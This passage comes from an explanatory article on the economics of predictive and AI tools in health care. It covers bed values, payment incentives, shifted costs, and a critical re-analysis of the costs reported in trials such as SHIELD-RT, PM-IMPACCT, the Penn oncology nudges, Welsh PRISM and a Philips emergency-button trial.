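| Health the two others would gain, before that cost | £24,000 |

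The health values are based on an assumed gain of 1.2 QALYs between the two patients, at £20,000 per QALY. Sandmann and colleagues favour the £14,000 figure for a health service that wants to do the most good with limited beds. That figure is four times the cash the hospital could save by leaving the bed empty. A freed bed can therefore be worth more to patients than its average cost while saving much less than that cost in cash. A business case that reports £14,000 as a saving would overstate the money available to the finance director.

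Hospital managers may value a freed bed at much less than the usual accounting figures. Page and colleagues asked 37 chief executives of large Australian public hospitals how much they would pay to free a bed for another use. The average was AU$216 a day for a ward bed and AU$436 for an intensive care bed, about a quarter and a seventh of the accounting figures. About a quarter of the executives would pay nothing. Some had already treated as many patients as their state would pay for, so another patient would only have added to their costs. Executives would also pay almost nothing when 85% of beds were occupied, so a bed freed in a quiet month has little value even to a hospital that is short of beds in winter.

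### Who keeps the money

The same avoided event can be a gain for a hospital under one payment system and a loss under another. Suppose that the payer's price for the care is €10,000, that providing it has a marginal cost of €3,000, and that the bed stays empty. Leaving aside the cost of the tool, one avoided event then has these effects:

| How the hospital earns its money | Event avoided | Hospital | Payer |
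|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment per admission | Deterioration of a patient already in hospital | +€3,000 | €0 |
| Fixed payment per admission | A whole admission | −€7,000 | +€10,000 |
| Fee for each service | Either | −€7,000 | +€10,000 |
| Fixed annual budget | Either | +€3,000 | €0 |

In every row, the hospital and the payer together are €3,000 better off. Payment rules determine who gets the saving and who may lose money, but they can't raise the total saving above the marginal cost of the avoided event.

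A fixed payment per admission gives hospitals a reason to buy ward alerts, because the payment stays the same when a patient avoids intensive care, but it gives them no reason to prevent admissions. Under fee-for-service, the invented hospital would lose €335,000 a year even on the ward alerts, made up of €175,000 in margin on the 25 events and €160,000 for the tool and alert handling. The insurer, which paid for none of this, would save €250,000. The medical savings that insurers claim, such as Cigna's projected $200 million, are reductions in what they pay, and the hospitals' own costs would fall by less.

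Kroon and colleagues expect hospitals to respond to lost income by raising other prices or filling the beds with other patients, and either response would reduce the insurer's saving. They see some promise in shared-savings agreements, in which the payer and the hospital divide the savings.

The size of a saving depends on whose money is counted. *Health Economic Analysis of an All-Virtual, At-Home Acute Care Model* compared 876 patients who received hospital-level care at home through an American programme with 1,590 similar patients who stayed in hospital. The programme avoided 3,504 bed days, which cut the hospital's variable costs by an estimated $10.31 million. After subtracting $4.03 million in lost revenue and about $0.7 million in running costs, the hospital's net saving was $5.60 million. But insurers and patients kept the money the hospital lost in revenue, so the combined saving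 for all three would be about $9.6 million.

Both totals depend on a variable cost of about $2,900 per bed day. Page and colleagues quote about a tenth of that, US$279, from earlier American research for the last day of a ward stay. Prices have risen since then, but not tenfold, so the programme's figure probably includes costs that other analysts would call fixed. At $279 a day, the avoided days would be worth less than $1 million, and the hospital would lose money.

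Fixed budgets let hospitals prevent admissions without losing revenue that year. Maryland has set most of its hospitals' revenue in advance since 2014 (HSCRC, *Final Recommendation for Deregulation, Repatriation, and Out-of-State Volume Policies*, 2024). A hospital that prevents admissions keeps that year's budget and saves the marginal cost of treating those patients. When patients move to another hospital in the state, half of the associated charges move to that hospital's budget the next year, on the reasoning that the other half covers fixed costs. The public gains financially from prevention only if the regulator later lowers the budget.

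A payer may have a fixed budget too, as a public health service does. If it pays hospitals per admission, each avoided admission leaves it with €10,000 for other patients, and it will normally spend the money on them. Its total spending stays the same, and the gain is the extra care. The same money can't be used both to lower taxes, as a politician may expect, and to shorten waiting lists, as a health service manager may expect.

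### Costs that move to someone else

Preventing a hospital admission often shifts care to GPs, district nurses and care agencies, whose costs don't appear in the hospital's accounts. *Moving care out of hospital won't save money, experts warn*, from the health think tank the Nuffield Trust, reports a review of English schemes which found that such care is often better for patients but unlikely to be cheaper in the short to medium term. The Nuffield Trust has also argued that general practice will need more staff, training and better premises to take on this work. An evaluation that counts the hospital's savings but leaves out the GP's extra hours will overstate the benefit.

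Savings can also go to people who paid nothing towards them. Monitor modelled reablement, a service that helps people regain their independence at home after an illness, in a typical suburban area. In the model, the service cost about £27 million over five years, which the health service might have to fund, and saved the hospital nothing. Local councils saved about £39 million on social care, and residents who pay for their own care saved about £32 million. The area as a whole saved more than it spent, but a health service manager who looked only at the health budget would turn the service down.

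Families, unlike those residents, may end up worse off. Suppose a woman takes a week off work to look after her father at home and loses €800 in wages. The hospital and the insurer both record a saving, and neither records the €800. If keeping him at home saved the hospital €500, society is €300 worse off. An evaluation from a societal perspective counts her lost wages, and it should also count the unpaid hours of a relative without a job. Economists can estimate the value of those hours, but evaluations that count only the hospital's or the payer's costs leave them out. Some families would gladly accept these losses to have a parent at home, and that preference counts as a benefit.

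### Delayed events and longer lives

Whether an event counts as avoided can depend on how long researchers keep looking. If they stop after 30 days, an admission delayed until day 40 looks like one that was prevented. If coaching only moves an emergency from March to June, the health service pays for both the coaching and the emergency. Delay itself saves little money. At the 3.5% annual discount rate NHS Wales uses to compare present and future costs, putting off a €3,000 expense for a year is worth about €100. The delay may be worth much more to the patient, who has had a better year.

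Measuring over a longer period can also show savings that a short study misses, because hospitals need time to close wards or cancel building plans. In Monitor's model, a team that treats people at home in an emergency or after early discharge eventually costs £502 for each hospital stay it replaces, compared with £618 in hospital. Over its first five years, though, the service costs £29 million and avoids £25 million of costs. Recruiting staff and winning referrals takes up to three years. These results are for a well-run service under optimistic assumptions. Monitor also expected demand for beds to grow by 1.7% a year, so the realistic benefit was not having to build another ward, which saves money compared with what the hospital would otherwise have spent but doesn't reduce this year's spending.

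Survival, however, raises long-run costs. Suppose that five of the 25 patients at the invented hospital would otherwise have died, and that each lives another four years and needs €6,000 of ordinary medical care a year. Their later care costs €120,000, which turns the €90,000 gain at average cost into a €30,000 loss and increases the €85,000 loss at marginal cost to €205,000.

Almost everyone would count the rehabilitation that follows directly from the illness. People disagree about unrelated care, such as a hip replacement three years later. One argument for including it is that somebody will have to pay for it, and would not have had to if the patient had died. Another is that an evaluation that counts four extra years of life as a benefit should also count what it costs to keep the person alive and well during them. Leaving those costs out favours treatments that lengthen life over treatments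 that make it better, because only the first kind adds years of medical bills.

The argument against counting the hip replacement is that it is a separate decision. Doctors will offer it because it is worth its cost, so that cost should not be counted against the alert that saved the patient's life. Including such costs also makes it look least worthwhile to save the people who need the most care, such as those with disabilities or several chronic illnesses. And if later medical bills count, so should the wages survivors earn, the taxes they pay and the care they give their grandchildren. A hospital's or insurer's accounts leave these out.

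Which side is right depends on the question. An estimate of whether a tool will lower health spending has to include the later care, because that care is health spending. An assessment of whether the tool is worth buying should include both the later care and the added life. If the five survivors' combined 20 extra years have an average quality of 0.7, they amount to 14 QALYs. Even with the loss at €205,000, the hospital's alerts would cost about €14,600 per QALY, which many health systems would consider good value.

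### Cost-effective is not cost-saving

Cost-effective tools are easily misreported as tools that save money, and an analysis from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, is an example. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) evaluated software that reads electrocardiograms for signs that the heart is pumping weakly. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and in this analysis 40% or less counted as low. People can have a low ejection fraction for years without symptoms, and early drug treatment reduces their risk of heart failure.

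The short-term figures came from a randomised trial with 22,641 patients who were having an electrocardiogram anyway. The software flagged 6% of patients in each group, but only clinicians in the intervention group saw the result. About half of their flagged patients then had a heart ultrasound, compared with 38% in the control group. Clinicians found a low ejection fraction in 0.9% of all patients in the intervention group and 0.6% in the control group.

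The trial did not follow patients for life, so Thao and colleagues used a model to project how earlier diagnosis would affect their health and Medicare's costs. Average lifetime costs rose by $386, from $224,564 to $224,950. Patients gained an average of 0.0139 QALYs, equivalent to about five days in full health. Dividing the extra cost by the extra health gives $27,858 per QALY, far below the $100,000 that American analysts commonly treat as acceptable. In outpatient clinics, the extra cost was only $10 per person, or $1,651 per QALY. Costs rose in every scenario the researchers reported.

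The *Becker's Hospital Review* headline "Mayo Clinic's AI-powered ECG saves thousands in medical costs" presented the result as a saving, but the article correctly gives $27,858 as a cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Medicare would spend that amount to gain a total of one QALY across about 72 patients.

The assumed price of $50 per reading by the software may be too low, because it leaves out the initial cost of installation, which was negligible at Mayo but could be higher elsewhere. Thao and colleagues calculate that the programme could cost another $309 per patient before it reached $50,000 per QALY. Several of these researchers have licensed this kind of software to Anumana or may profit from its sale.

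The model also seems to leave out much of the cost of survivors' later care. For people with normal hearts, it includes at least $3,591 a year for ordinary medical care, and more as they age. For people with a low ejection fraction, it includes only about $2,560 per year of life, which is too little to cover ordinary care as well as heart treatment. Screening gives this group an average of 0.08 extra years of life. Adding ordinary care for those years, at the model's lowest and highest rates for people with normal hearts, would raise the group's cost per QALY from about $13,000 to between $19,000 and $72,000. Even the highest figure is below $100,000, so the screening could still be worth buying, but its net cost to Medicare would be higher.

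## Trials in hospitals and clinics that measured costs

The trials of hospital alerts described earlier measured deaths, transfers and hours in hospital, so estimating savings from their results requires assigning prices to those outcomes. A few other trials compared costs between the randomised groups. Their results were mixed, and what staff did after a prediction varied widely between trials.

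### Extra check-ups during radiotherapy

The most favourable result comes from SHIELD-RT, a trial at Duke University's cancer centre. Outpatients having radiotherapy often go to an emergency department or are admitted to hospital because of side effects, the cancer itself or another illness. Hong, Eclov and colleagues (2020), in *System for High-Intensity Evaluation During Radiation Therapy (SHIELD-RT)*, tested whether a second weekly check-up would prevent some of these visits and admissions.

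Every Friday in the first half of 2019, the researchers ran a machine-learning model on the patients who had started treatment that week. The model used each patient's health record and treatment plan to estimate the chance of an emergency visit or unplanned admission before the treatment ended. The estimate was 10% or more for 361 of 963 courses of treatment. The researchers randomised 311 of these courses, 157 to the usual weekly check-up and 154 to two check-ups a week. Doctors could add visits in either group, and they did not know that the model had flagged the patients in the weekly group.

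During treatment, 22.3% of the weekly group needed acute care, compared with 12.3% of the twice-weekly group (confidence interval for the difference: 1.6 to 18.3 percentage points). The extra check-ups typically took five minutes and required no tests. Hong and colleagues are unsure why the check-ups worked. Clinicians may have adjusted medicines sooner or given fluids in the clinic, or the contact may have reassured people. The twice-weekly group made 26 fewer acute visits during treatment, but only half of that reduction came from problems that Medicare's administrators class as preventable, such as dehydration, nausea and pain. Either the official list omits some preventable problems or chance contributed to the result.

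*Health Care Cost Reductions with Machine Learning-Directed Evaluations during Radiation Therapy* (Natesan, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) then added up medical costs during treatment and for 15 days afterwards. Over that longer period, patients made 0.47 acute visits per course with weekly check-ups and 0.31 with twice-weekly ones. After adjustment for differences between the patients, total costs averaged $3,110 per course with weekly check-ups and $1,494 with twice-weekly ones, a saving of $1,616. The twice-weekly total includes $155 for the extra check-ups, so other costs fell by $1,771. Dividing that by the 0.16 visits avoided gives about $11,000 per avoided visit.

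That exceeds the cost of a typical visit in the trial. An earlier conference abstract, *Impact of machine learning-directed on-treatment evaluations on cost of acute care visits* (Natesan, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), gives raw acute care costs that work out to about $8,500 per visit in the weekly group and $6,400 in the twice-weekly group. Fewer visits therefore explain about two-thirds of the difference in raw costs, and cheaper visits explain the rest. Patients seen twice a week may have been less ill when they reached the hospital, but the weekly group may also have included a few very long stays by chance. The standard deviation of the weekly group's costs was $11,568, nearly three times the average, which usually means that a few patients account for much of the total.

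### How certain the radiotherapy saving is

The published confidence interval for the $1,616 saving, $1,450 to $1,783, is inconsistent with the published P value of 0.03. An interval that narrow would put the estimate about 19 standard errors from zero, giving a P value far below 0.03. A P value of 0.03 implies an interval of roughly $160 to $3,100. The standard deviations in the 2021 abstract also imply a wide interval, about $30 to $4,100, around a raw saving of $2,063 on acute care. Perhaps the narrow interval describes variation in the statistical model's predicted costs rather than uncertainty about the effect of the check-ups, but this is a guess.

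Without adjustment for patients' illnesses, the saving in total costs is larger but less certain. 2 Minute Medicine, which summarises medical research for clinicians, reports it as $2,138 per course, with an interval from a $55 loss to a $4,331 gain (P=0.06). The saving on acute care alone was $2,293, and the $155 difference is the cost of the extra check-ups. The saving in total costs is therefore statistically significant only with the adjustment. Adjusting for patients' illnesses is reasonable, because it removes some of the random variation. But Natesan and colleagues describe their economic analysis as post hoc, and researchers who plan an analysis after a trial have more freedom to choose what to adjust for.

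The trial was also too small to measure costs well. Hong and colleagues chose the number of courses to detect a halving of the share of patients who needed acute care. Given how much costs varied, they would have needed about 670 courses, more than twice as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a saving of $2,138.

Fixed costs are less of a problem here than they were for the invented hospital. According to 2 Minute Medicine, variable costs fell by $1,115 per course of treatment, about half of the total saving, although the confidence interval for this figure also includes zero. At Duke, avoiding one acute visit took about 18 short extra check-ups, which cost a total of about $970. If an acute visit costs $11,000 in full, the check-ups pay for themselves once avoiding the visit reduces actual spending by 9% of that amount. The Chicago study, which gave the lowest estimate in the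 previous section, put the variable share of costs at 16%.

Those sums leave out the cost of running the model. Hong, Eclov and colleagues (2022) recorded the time this took in *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic*. A trainee medical physicist spent about five hours a week extracting the data, partly because the clinic's software labelled new courses of treatment inconsistently, and the lead investigator spent another hour and a half producing the predictions and notifying staff. At an assumed $100 an hour, this time adds about $50 per flagged course and raises the break-even share from 9% to about 12%. The check-ups would still pay for themselves on the Chicago estimate, if the central estimate of their effect is right.

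Duke might not receive the savings, though. American insurers pay a single price for a course of radiotherapy, which already covers check-ups during treatment. The clinic would therefore earn nothing more for the extra visits, while the insurer would pay for fewer admissions.

### Extra care or better selection

SHIELD-RT randomised only patients whom the model had classed as high risk, so it tested the extra check-ups and not the use of the model to select them. Hong and colleagues accept that a simpler model might have produced the same results. They considered randomising all patients to be assessed by the model or not, but only 7.9% of all courses led to acute care during treatment, so they would have needed a much larger trial.

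Choosing which patients get extra check-ups in some way clearly helps. Of the courses that the model rated as low risk, 2.7% led to acute care. If extra check-ups prevented the same proportion of those events as in the high-risk group, the clinic would have to provide them for about 80 low-risk courses to keep one patient out of acute care, compared with ten high-risk courses.

A clinic could do part of this selection without machine learning. The model flagged 147 of the 160 courses that included chemotherapy, but only 5 of the 261 that used stereotactic treatment, a precise form of radiotherapy that usually takes few sessions. A rule to see everyone on chemotherapy twice a week would have covered about two-fifths of the flagged courses and added only 13 others. The model mainly contributed by flagging the other 214, and the trial can't show whether clinicians would have found those patients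 themselves. When clinicians estimated the risk of patients in the twice-weekly group, their estimates clustered around 10% and matched the outcomes only loosely. But they already knew that the model had estimated these patients' risk at 10% or more, which may have influenced their answers.

Researchers have since tested the model's predictions at other institutions, according to *Machine Learning Holds Promise for Predicting Acute Care Risk*, a report from the American Society for Radiation Oncology. Good predictions elsewhere would make the model easier to adopt, but they would not show that five-minute check-ups save as much money in a clinic that already sees its sickest patients more often.

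### A risk display on a heart floor

In a trial at the University of Virginia, care cost more for patients in beds with a predictive display than for patients in ordinary beds. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for the trial, which took place on an 85-bed floor for people who had heart disease or were recovering from heart and chest surgery. The display's software, CoMET, combines signals from heart monitors with laboratory results and nurses' measurements. Every 15 minutes, it updates an estimate of how far a patient's risk of deterioration has risen.

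The researchers randomised clusters of rooms, of about six beds each, to display the score or not. They re-randomised the clusters every two months over a planned 20 months. For patients in display beds, staff also discussed the score on ward rounds and entered it in the record. If the score rose by two or more points within three hours, a guideline suggested that the nurse assess the patient and consider telling a doctor or nurse practitioner. The trial did not require anyone to act. One of its hypotheses was that the display would reduce the hospital's costs.

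Malpass, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Based Risk Analytics for Early Detection*, reported the costs and charges of 10,422 patients. They found differences of 10% to 22% in favour of standard care, both among all patients and among those at risk of deterioration. A preprint from the same trial, *Economic impacts of artificial intelligence (AI)-based risk analytics for clinical deterioration*, gives a range of 9.3% to 12.2%, also in favour of standard care. The size of the difference therefore seems to depend a good deal on the analysis.

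One explanation is that the display itself raised costs. Malpass and colleagues think an early warning may lead staff to start treatment sooner and continue it longer, and that patients may do better as a result. A nurse who sees a rising score might ask for blood cultures, start oxygen or call the rapid response team, including for some patients who would have recovered without these measures.

Figures in the trial's plan help test whether such responses could add 10% to the average bill. In older records, the score rose by more than two points two or three times a day on each of the floor's three wards. The floor expected about 17 admissions a day, so there would be roughly one such rise for every two or three patients. To add 10% to the average bill, the response to each rise would have to cost 20% to 30% as much as an average admission. Blood tests and closer observation would not cost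 that much, but a transfer to intensive care could. Staff could also respond to a high score that was not rising, so the display may have affected more patients than this calculation assumes.

The other explanation is that sicker patients ended up in the display beds. A patient's room determined the patient's group, and hospital patients often change rooms. Malpass and colleagues found that, among patients who changed beds, those who moved to a display bed were sicker. Anyone on the floor could see which beds had the display, and a nurse who was worried about a patient might prefer one. The display group would then cost more even if the display had no effect.

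The planners expected to lose 11% of patients from the main analysis because they would change rooms or their room would switch groups. If 11% of the patients in each group had moved there from the other, and everyone else cost the same, the patients who moved into display beds would need to cost about 1.9 times as much as those who moved out to make the display group cost 10% more. That is plausible on a heart floor, where some patients move because they have deteriorated. They would need to cost three times as much to produce a 22% difference, which is harder to believe.

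Moves between beds can explain the result only if they changed which group a patient was counted in. Malpass and colleagues analysed the trial by intention to treat, which normally means that patients stay in the group to which chance first assigned them. Under a strict version of that rule, a sick patient who moves from an ordinary bed to a display bed still counts as an ordinary-bed patient. Such moves would make a real difference look smaller but would not create a false one. Bed choice could therefore explain the result only if the analysis followed patients to their new beds or if staff steered sicker patients towards display beds when they first arrived. The second is possible because staff, not the researchers, chose the bed for each new patient.

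Sicker patients in the display beds still seem more likely than the display itself to explain most of the difference. The figures cover the whole admission, including any heart operation. The display cannot affect the operation, which can cost more than all the ward care that follows. A slightly higher share of surgical patients in the display beds could therefore raise the average cost by several per cent. For the display to have the same effect, it would have had to trigger very expensive responses often. Malpass and colleagues doubt that the cost of the entire stay is the best measure. Counting only the costs after patients reached the ward, and grouping patients by their first bed there, would reduce the problem.

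Even on this reading, the trial does not support the claim that the display saves money. The display group's costs were 10% higher, so if the display had cut costs by 5%, the difference between the patients would have had to raise them by about 15%.

### Prompts about patients near the end of life

A trial in nine cancer clinics of the University of Pennsylvania's health system used a model to estimate patients' chance of dying within 180 days. Prompts then encouraged oncologists to hold serious-illness conversations, in which they discuss what patients understand about their illness and what matters most to them. *Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology* (2024) used the trial to examine spending at the end of life. Such conversations may lead patients to choose less aggressive treatment. Any saving would then come from less treatment near death, not from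 predicting and preventing emergencies.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of three kinds of prompt. Oncologists received a weekly email comparing how often they and their colleagues held serious illness conversations, a weekly list of high-risk patients with upcoming appointments, and a text message on the morning of each such appointment unless they opted out. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which all the clinics began with usual care and groups of them started using the prompts at four-week intervals, in random order, until every group had them.

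The trial covered 20,506 patients. Oncologists recorded a conversation at 3.4% of appointments with high-risk patients before the prompts and at 13.5% afterwards. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The trial found no clear change in intensive care use, deaths in hospital or hospice enrolment. If the prompts reduced spending, the savings therefore more likely came from reduced use of cancer drugs than from avoided hospital care.

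The fall in treatment during the last two weeks of life would not save much by itself. If a late treatment costs $10,000 (an invented figure), treating 2.9 fewer patients per 100 deaths saves $290 per death. Manz and colleagues' adjusted estimate, a 75% reduction in the odds of late treatment, would lower the share of dying patients treated that late to about 3% and save about $760 per death. A much larger saving would require patients to stop treatment weeks or months earlier. Patients who prefer to stop might still welcome the fall in late treatment, but Manz and colleagues did not measure patients' mood or quality of life.

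Any change near death is harder to interpret because every clinic had the prompts by November 2019, which left no usual-care clinics for comparison from then until the trial ended in April 2020. The first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people avoided hospitals, fell within that period. Only 231 of the 1,188 deaths in the analysis of late treatment belonged to the usual-care period, and 24 of those patients received late treatment. The analysis adjusts for changes over time, but with so few cases the adjustment strongly affects the result. The raw figures imply a reduction of about 30% in the odds of late treatment, compared with 75% after adjustment.

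It is also unclear how much the predictions contributed. Among patients whom the model had not flagged, conversations rose from 0.9% to 3.0% of appointments. Because these patients had far more appointments than flagged patients, they account for more than half of the additional conversations in the raw figures. The text messages concerned only high-risk patients, but the emails comparing doctors with their colleagues counted conversations with all patients. These comparisons may therefore have caused much of the increase, and a clinic can email them to doctors without using a model.

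*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a later trial with 4,450 patients, tested prompts to clinicians, patients or both. Prompting both groups only marginally increased recorded conversations compared with an active control. Increases beyond the earlier rise may therefore be hard to achieve in places that already encourage these conversations.

The InterACT trial in three large Australian hospitals also used a stepped-wedge design. Its staff identified patients at risk of imminent death or deterioration and told the teams treating them. *A cost-consequence analysis of a nudge intervention to improve hospital care* reported a cost of A$72 for each at-risk admission, plus about A$23 for setting up the service at each site. The intervention did not reduce the cost of intensive care admissions, length of stay, emergency calls or deaths in hospital.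 The trial tested what happens after a clinical team learns that a patient is at risk, so its result is relevant to predictive AI no matter how a hospital identifies those patients.

The trial was too small to show whether the service covered its cost. The service had to save only A$95 per admission to do so, but the confidence interval for the difference in admission costs runs from about A$2,300 in one direction to A$3,300 in the other. Detecting a saving of A$95 reliably would take well over a thousand times as many admissions. When an intervention is cheap and the cost of patients' care is high and variable, a trial of ordinary size can rule out a very large saving or loss, but it can't show whether the intervention breaks even.

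### What the interventions asked staff to do

SHIELD-RT specified what staff would do after a prediction. Every flagged patient in the intervention group was scheduled for a second check-up each week, and the radiotherapy team saw an alert to send the patient to an examination room. Of 557 extra check-ups, 444 took place. Hong and colleagues attributed most of the missed ones to staff overlooking the alert or patients forgetting. A manager could estimate the cost of this response before the trial, because nobody had to decide whether a flagged patient needed a check-up or what it should include.

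In Virginia, the staff decided for themselves how to respond to a rising score. Keim-Malpass and colleagues had learned from earlier work that clinicians prefer guidance that leaves room for their own judgement. A rising score can also have many causes, so a fixed response might have been useless for some patients and harmful for others. But one nurse may check on the patient again after an hour while another sets off a series of tests, so the cost of acting on a prediction, *c* in the inequality at the start, depends on hundreds of separate decisions.

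The Pennsylvania prompts recommended a specific action, a conversation with the patient, but oncologists could skip it. Even when they received a text message on the morning of the appointment, they recorded no conversation at more than 86% of appointments with high-risk patients. Some of those patients probably weren't ready for one or had another appointment soon. A long conversation is also much harder to fit into a busy clinic than a five-minute check-up.

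The trials' settings also differed, so their results don't establish that fixed responses save money and open ones don't. A radiotherapy patient at home sees the oncologist once a week, so a second visit doubles that contact and can catch problems that would otherwise have grown for days. Patients on a heart floor already have monitors and nurses nearby around the clock, so a display adds much less to what the staff know. The Duke patients also tended to have side effects that a clinic can treat early. To separate the effects of instruction and setting, researchers could install the same display on similar wards and randomly assign each ward either to require a bedside assessment when the score rises or to let staff choose how to respond.

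## Trials of predicting emergencies among people living at home

People living at home may go weeks without seeing a clinician, so their GP can learn something new from a risk score. The GP still has to find a way to prevent the emergency. When researchers gave such scores to general practices in south Wales, patients used more hospital care and the NHS spent more on them.

### Risk scores in Welsh general practices

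*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) tested PRISM, software that estimates each patient's risk of an emergency admission over the next year. PRISM is an older statistical model, documented in 2008, that combines 37 variables from hospital records, GP records and an index of local deprivation. Its AUC of 0.75 was similar to that of other tools of its time.

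The stepped-wedge trial covered 32 practices and 230,099 patients. Groups of neighbouring practices received PRISM in random order over about a year. Staff had two hours of training and could ask two local GPs for advice. The trainers suggested home visits, appointments initiated by the practice and reviews with other services for high-risk patients, but staff decided for themselves what to do.

With PRISM, emergency admissions were 1% higher, emergency department visits 3% higher and outpatient visits 5% higher, after adjustment for trends, seasons and differences between patients. NHS costs rose by £76 per patient a year (confidence interval £46 to £106). The software, training and staff time spent using PRISM cost 11 pence per patient in the first year, so almost all of the increase came from the care patients received.

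### How a risk score can increase the use of care

A GP who contacts a high-risk patient may find an illness that nobody was treating. Evans, Dale and colleagues (2021), in *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*, interviewed staff at 18 of the practices. One GP said of patients invited in to plan their care, "we ended up admitting them because we'd seen them and they looked unwell". Snooks and colleagues suspect that the scores also made GPs more willing to send high-risk patients to hospital. The *r* in the inequality at the start would then be negative, because contacting patients would add admissions instead of preventing them.

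Some of those admissions may have helped. Patients who answered the survey reported slightly better physical health once their practice had PRISM. But they were slightly less satisfied with their care, their overall quality of life was no better, and death rates did not change.

The trial can't separate the effect of the scores from that of a payment scheme that ran at the same time. The Welsh Government paid practices to list the 5% of patients at highest risk, review a tenth of them and hold at least four meetings a year about their care. Practices received the money throughout the trial but did not have to carry out the reviews until they had PRISM. The trial therefore compared having both PRISM and paid reviews with having neither. According to Evans and colleagues, practices used PRISM mainly to earn the payment, and most applied it to fewer than 0.5% of their patients over a few weeks.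 At the end of the study, only two of the practices interviewed were still using it after submitting their reports.

Reviews of so few patients are unlikely to explain most of the £76. The trial's results by risk group make it possible to work out where the increase came from:

| Predicted risk | Share of patients | Rise in yearly cost per person | Contribution to the average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
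| Lowest 80% | 79.5% | £61 | £49 |
| Next 15% | 14.9% | £137 | £20 |
| Next 4.5% | 4.5% | £134 (not significant) | £6 |
| Highest 0.5% | 0.5% | £908 (not significant) | £4 |

The groups' contributions add up to £79 instead of £76 because Snooks and colleagues estimated each group separately. Nearly 90% of the increase came from people outside the top 5%, and the practices had no reason to look these people up. A list of the sickest patients seems unlikely to have raised spending on the healthiest four-fifths.

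Part of the increase may come from the statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, yearly costs averaged £1,535 without PRISM and £1,548 with it, a difference of £13. In a stepped-wedge trial, the intervention always comes later than usual care, so the result depends on how well the analysis removes changes that would have happened anyway. With more than 200,000 patients, even a small error in that adjustment can produce a statistically significant difference.

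The percentages also come from an analysis of logarithms, a common way to handle uneven data that reduces the influence of the few patients with very many admissions. But the NHS pays for every admission. In ordinary counts, the adjusted number of emergency admissions rose by about five per 1,000 patients a year overall and fell slightly among the 5% at highest risk. Snooks and colleagues quote English figures that imply an average cost of about £2,400 per emergency admission. At that cost, five more admissions per 1,000 people would add £12 per person, about a sixth of the £76.

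The trial therefore gives little support to the claim that PRISM saves money, but the £76 is a doubtful measure of the harm. The trial also does not show whether the reviews saved money on the patients who received them. For the 0.5% at highest risk, the confidence interval runs from a saving of £810 a year to an extra cost of £2,625. A saving of £810 on each of those patients would equal about £4 per registered patient, many times the cost of the software, but the trial could not have distinguished a saving of that size from chance.

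A newer model might have ranked patients better, but GPs told Evans and colleagues that they already knew most of the people at the top of the list. Some thought that patients at medium risk had more to gain from extra care. The practices also had little new care to offer, because a plan to give them more access to community teams was never carried out. A review of 36 programmes for patients at risk of hospital admission, cited by Snooks and colleagues, also found no reduction in the use of services.

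England committed £480 million to a similar scheme between 2014 and 2017. More than 95% of practices took part, and most of them used risk prediction software. A planned national evaluation never took place.

### Emergency buttons and nurses' calls in Massachusetts

An American trial by Philips, a health technology company, and Partners HealthCare, a Massachusetts hospital group now called Mass General Brigham, reported a much better result. It tested predictions for older people who had an emergency button at home, worn as a necklace or bracelet, that connected them to a response centre. A model used records of earlier calls, age and medical conditions to estimate each person's risk of going to an emergency department by ambulance in the next 30 days. Its AUC was 0.78, only a little higher than PRISM's.

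The researchers enrolled 370 people and analysed 331, whose median age was 80. Everyone had a button. For six months, a nurse saw the intervention group's daily risk scores and phoned anyone the model flagged. The nurse asked about symptoms, pain and daily activities, and could arrange further help, such as a home visit or a doctor's appointment.

Nikolova-Simons, Golas and colleagues (2021) reported in *A randomized trial examining the effect of predictive analytics and tailored interventions* that this care lowered annual costs by 20%, from $17,687 to $14,209 per patient (P=0.04). The trial measured costs for only 180 days, so the researchers extrapolated the six-month trend to day 360 to estimate annual costs.

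The published table shows that control patients cost an average of $9,002 over the six months, with a standard deviation of $22,047. Intervention patients cost $7,182, with a standard deviation of $13,304. There were 172 patients in the first group and 159 in the second, so the standard error of the difference is

√(22,047² / 172 + 13,304² / 159) ≈ $1,985

The difference of $1,820 is less than one standard error, which gives a P value of about 0.36. The confidence interval runs from a saving of about $5,700 per patient to an extra cost of about $2,100. These figures do not show whether the intervention raised or lowered costs.

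The published P value is so much lower because the test used 12 running totals of group costs and ignored how much costs varied among the 331 patients. The researchers added up each group's costs to day 30, day 60 and so on to day 180, then fitted a straight line to each group's six totals. Fitting lines to the totals in the paper gives exactly the published slopes, $8,522 a day for the control group and $2,049 a day less for the intervention group.

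Running totals nearly always lie close to a straight line, because each one includes all the earlier ones. If a patient has a $70,000 operation on day 20, it raises all six totals, and the test treats them as six separate pieces of evidence. Using weekly instead of monthly totals would probably have made the P value even smaller without adding any patients. The test measures how steadily each group's bills accumulated. Testing the intervention requires estimating how much the two groups would have differed if chance had divided the patients another way.

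### Why a few patients decide the result

In the control group, 135 of the 172 patients had no hospital admission during the six months. The 15 patients admitted more than once had hospital stays that cost $740,000, nearly half of the whole group's cost.

Two admissions in the trial were for heart-valve disease, at an average of $73,659 each. A nurse's telephone call would probably not have prevented either one. The published spread of admission costs shows that both must have been in the control group, where they raised the average cost per patient by $856. If chance had put them in the intervention group instead, the $1,820 saving would have shrunk to less than $40.

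Researchers can't solve this by leaving out the most expensive patients, because a programme that prevents a few very long stays might save most of its money on exactly those people. They need larger trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

In the control group, the standard deviation was 2.45 times the average cost. Detecting a 20% difference would therefore require 15.7 × (2.45 / 0.20)², or about 2,350, patients in each group. Detecting a 10% difference would require four times as many, because the difference is squared in the formula. With about 165 patients in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a fall in costs of about three-quarters or more.

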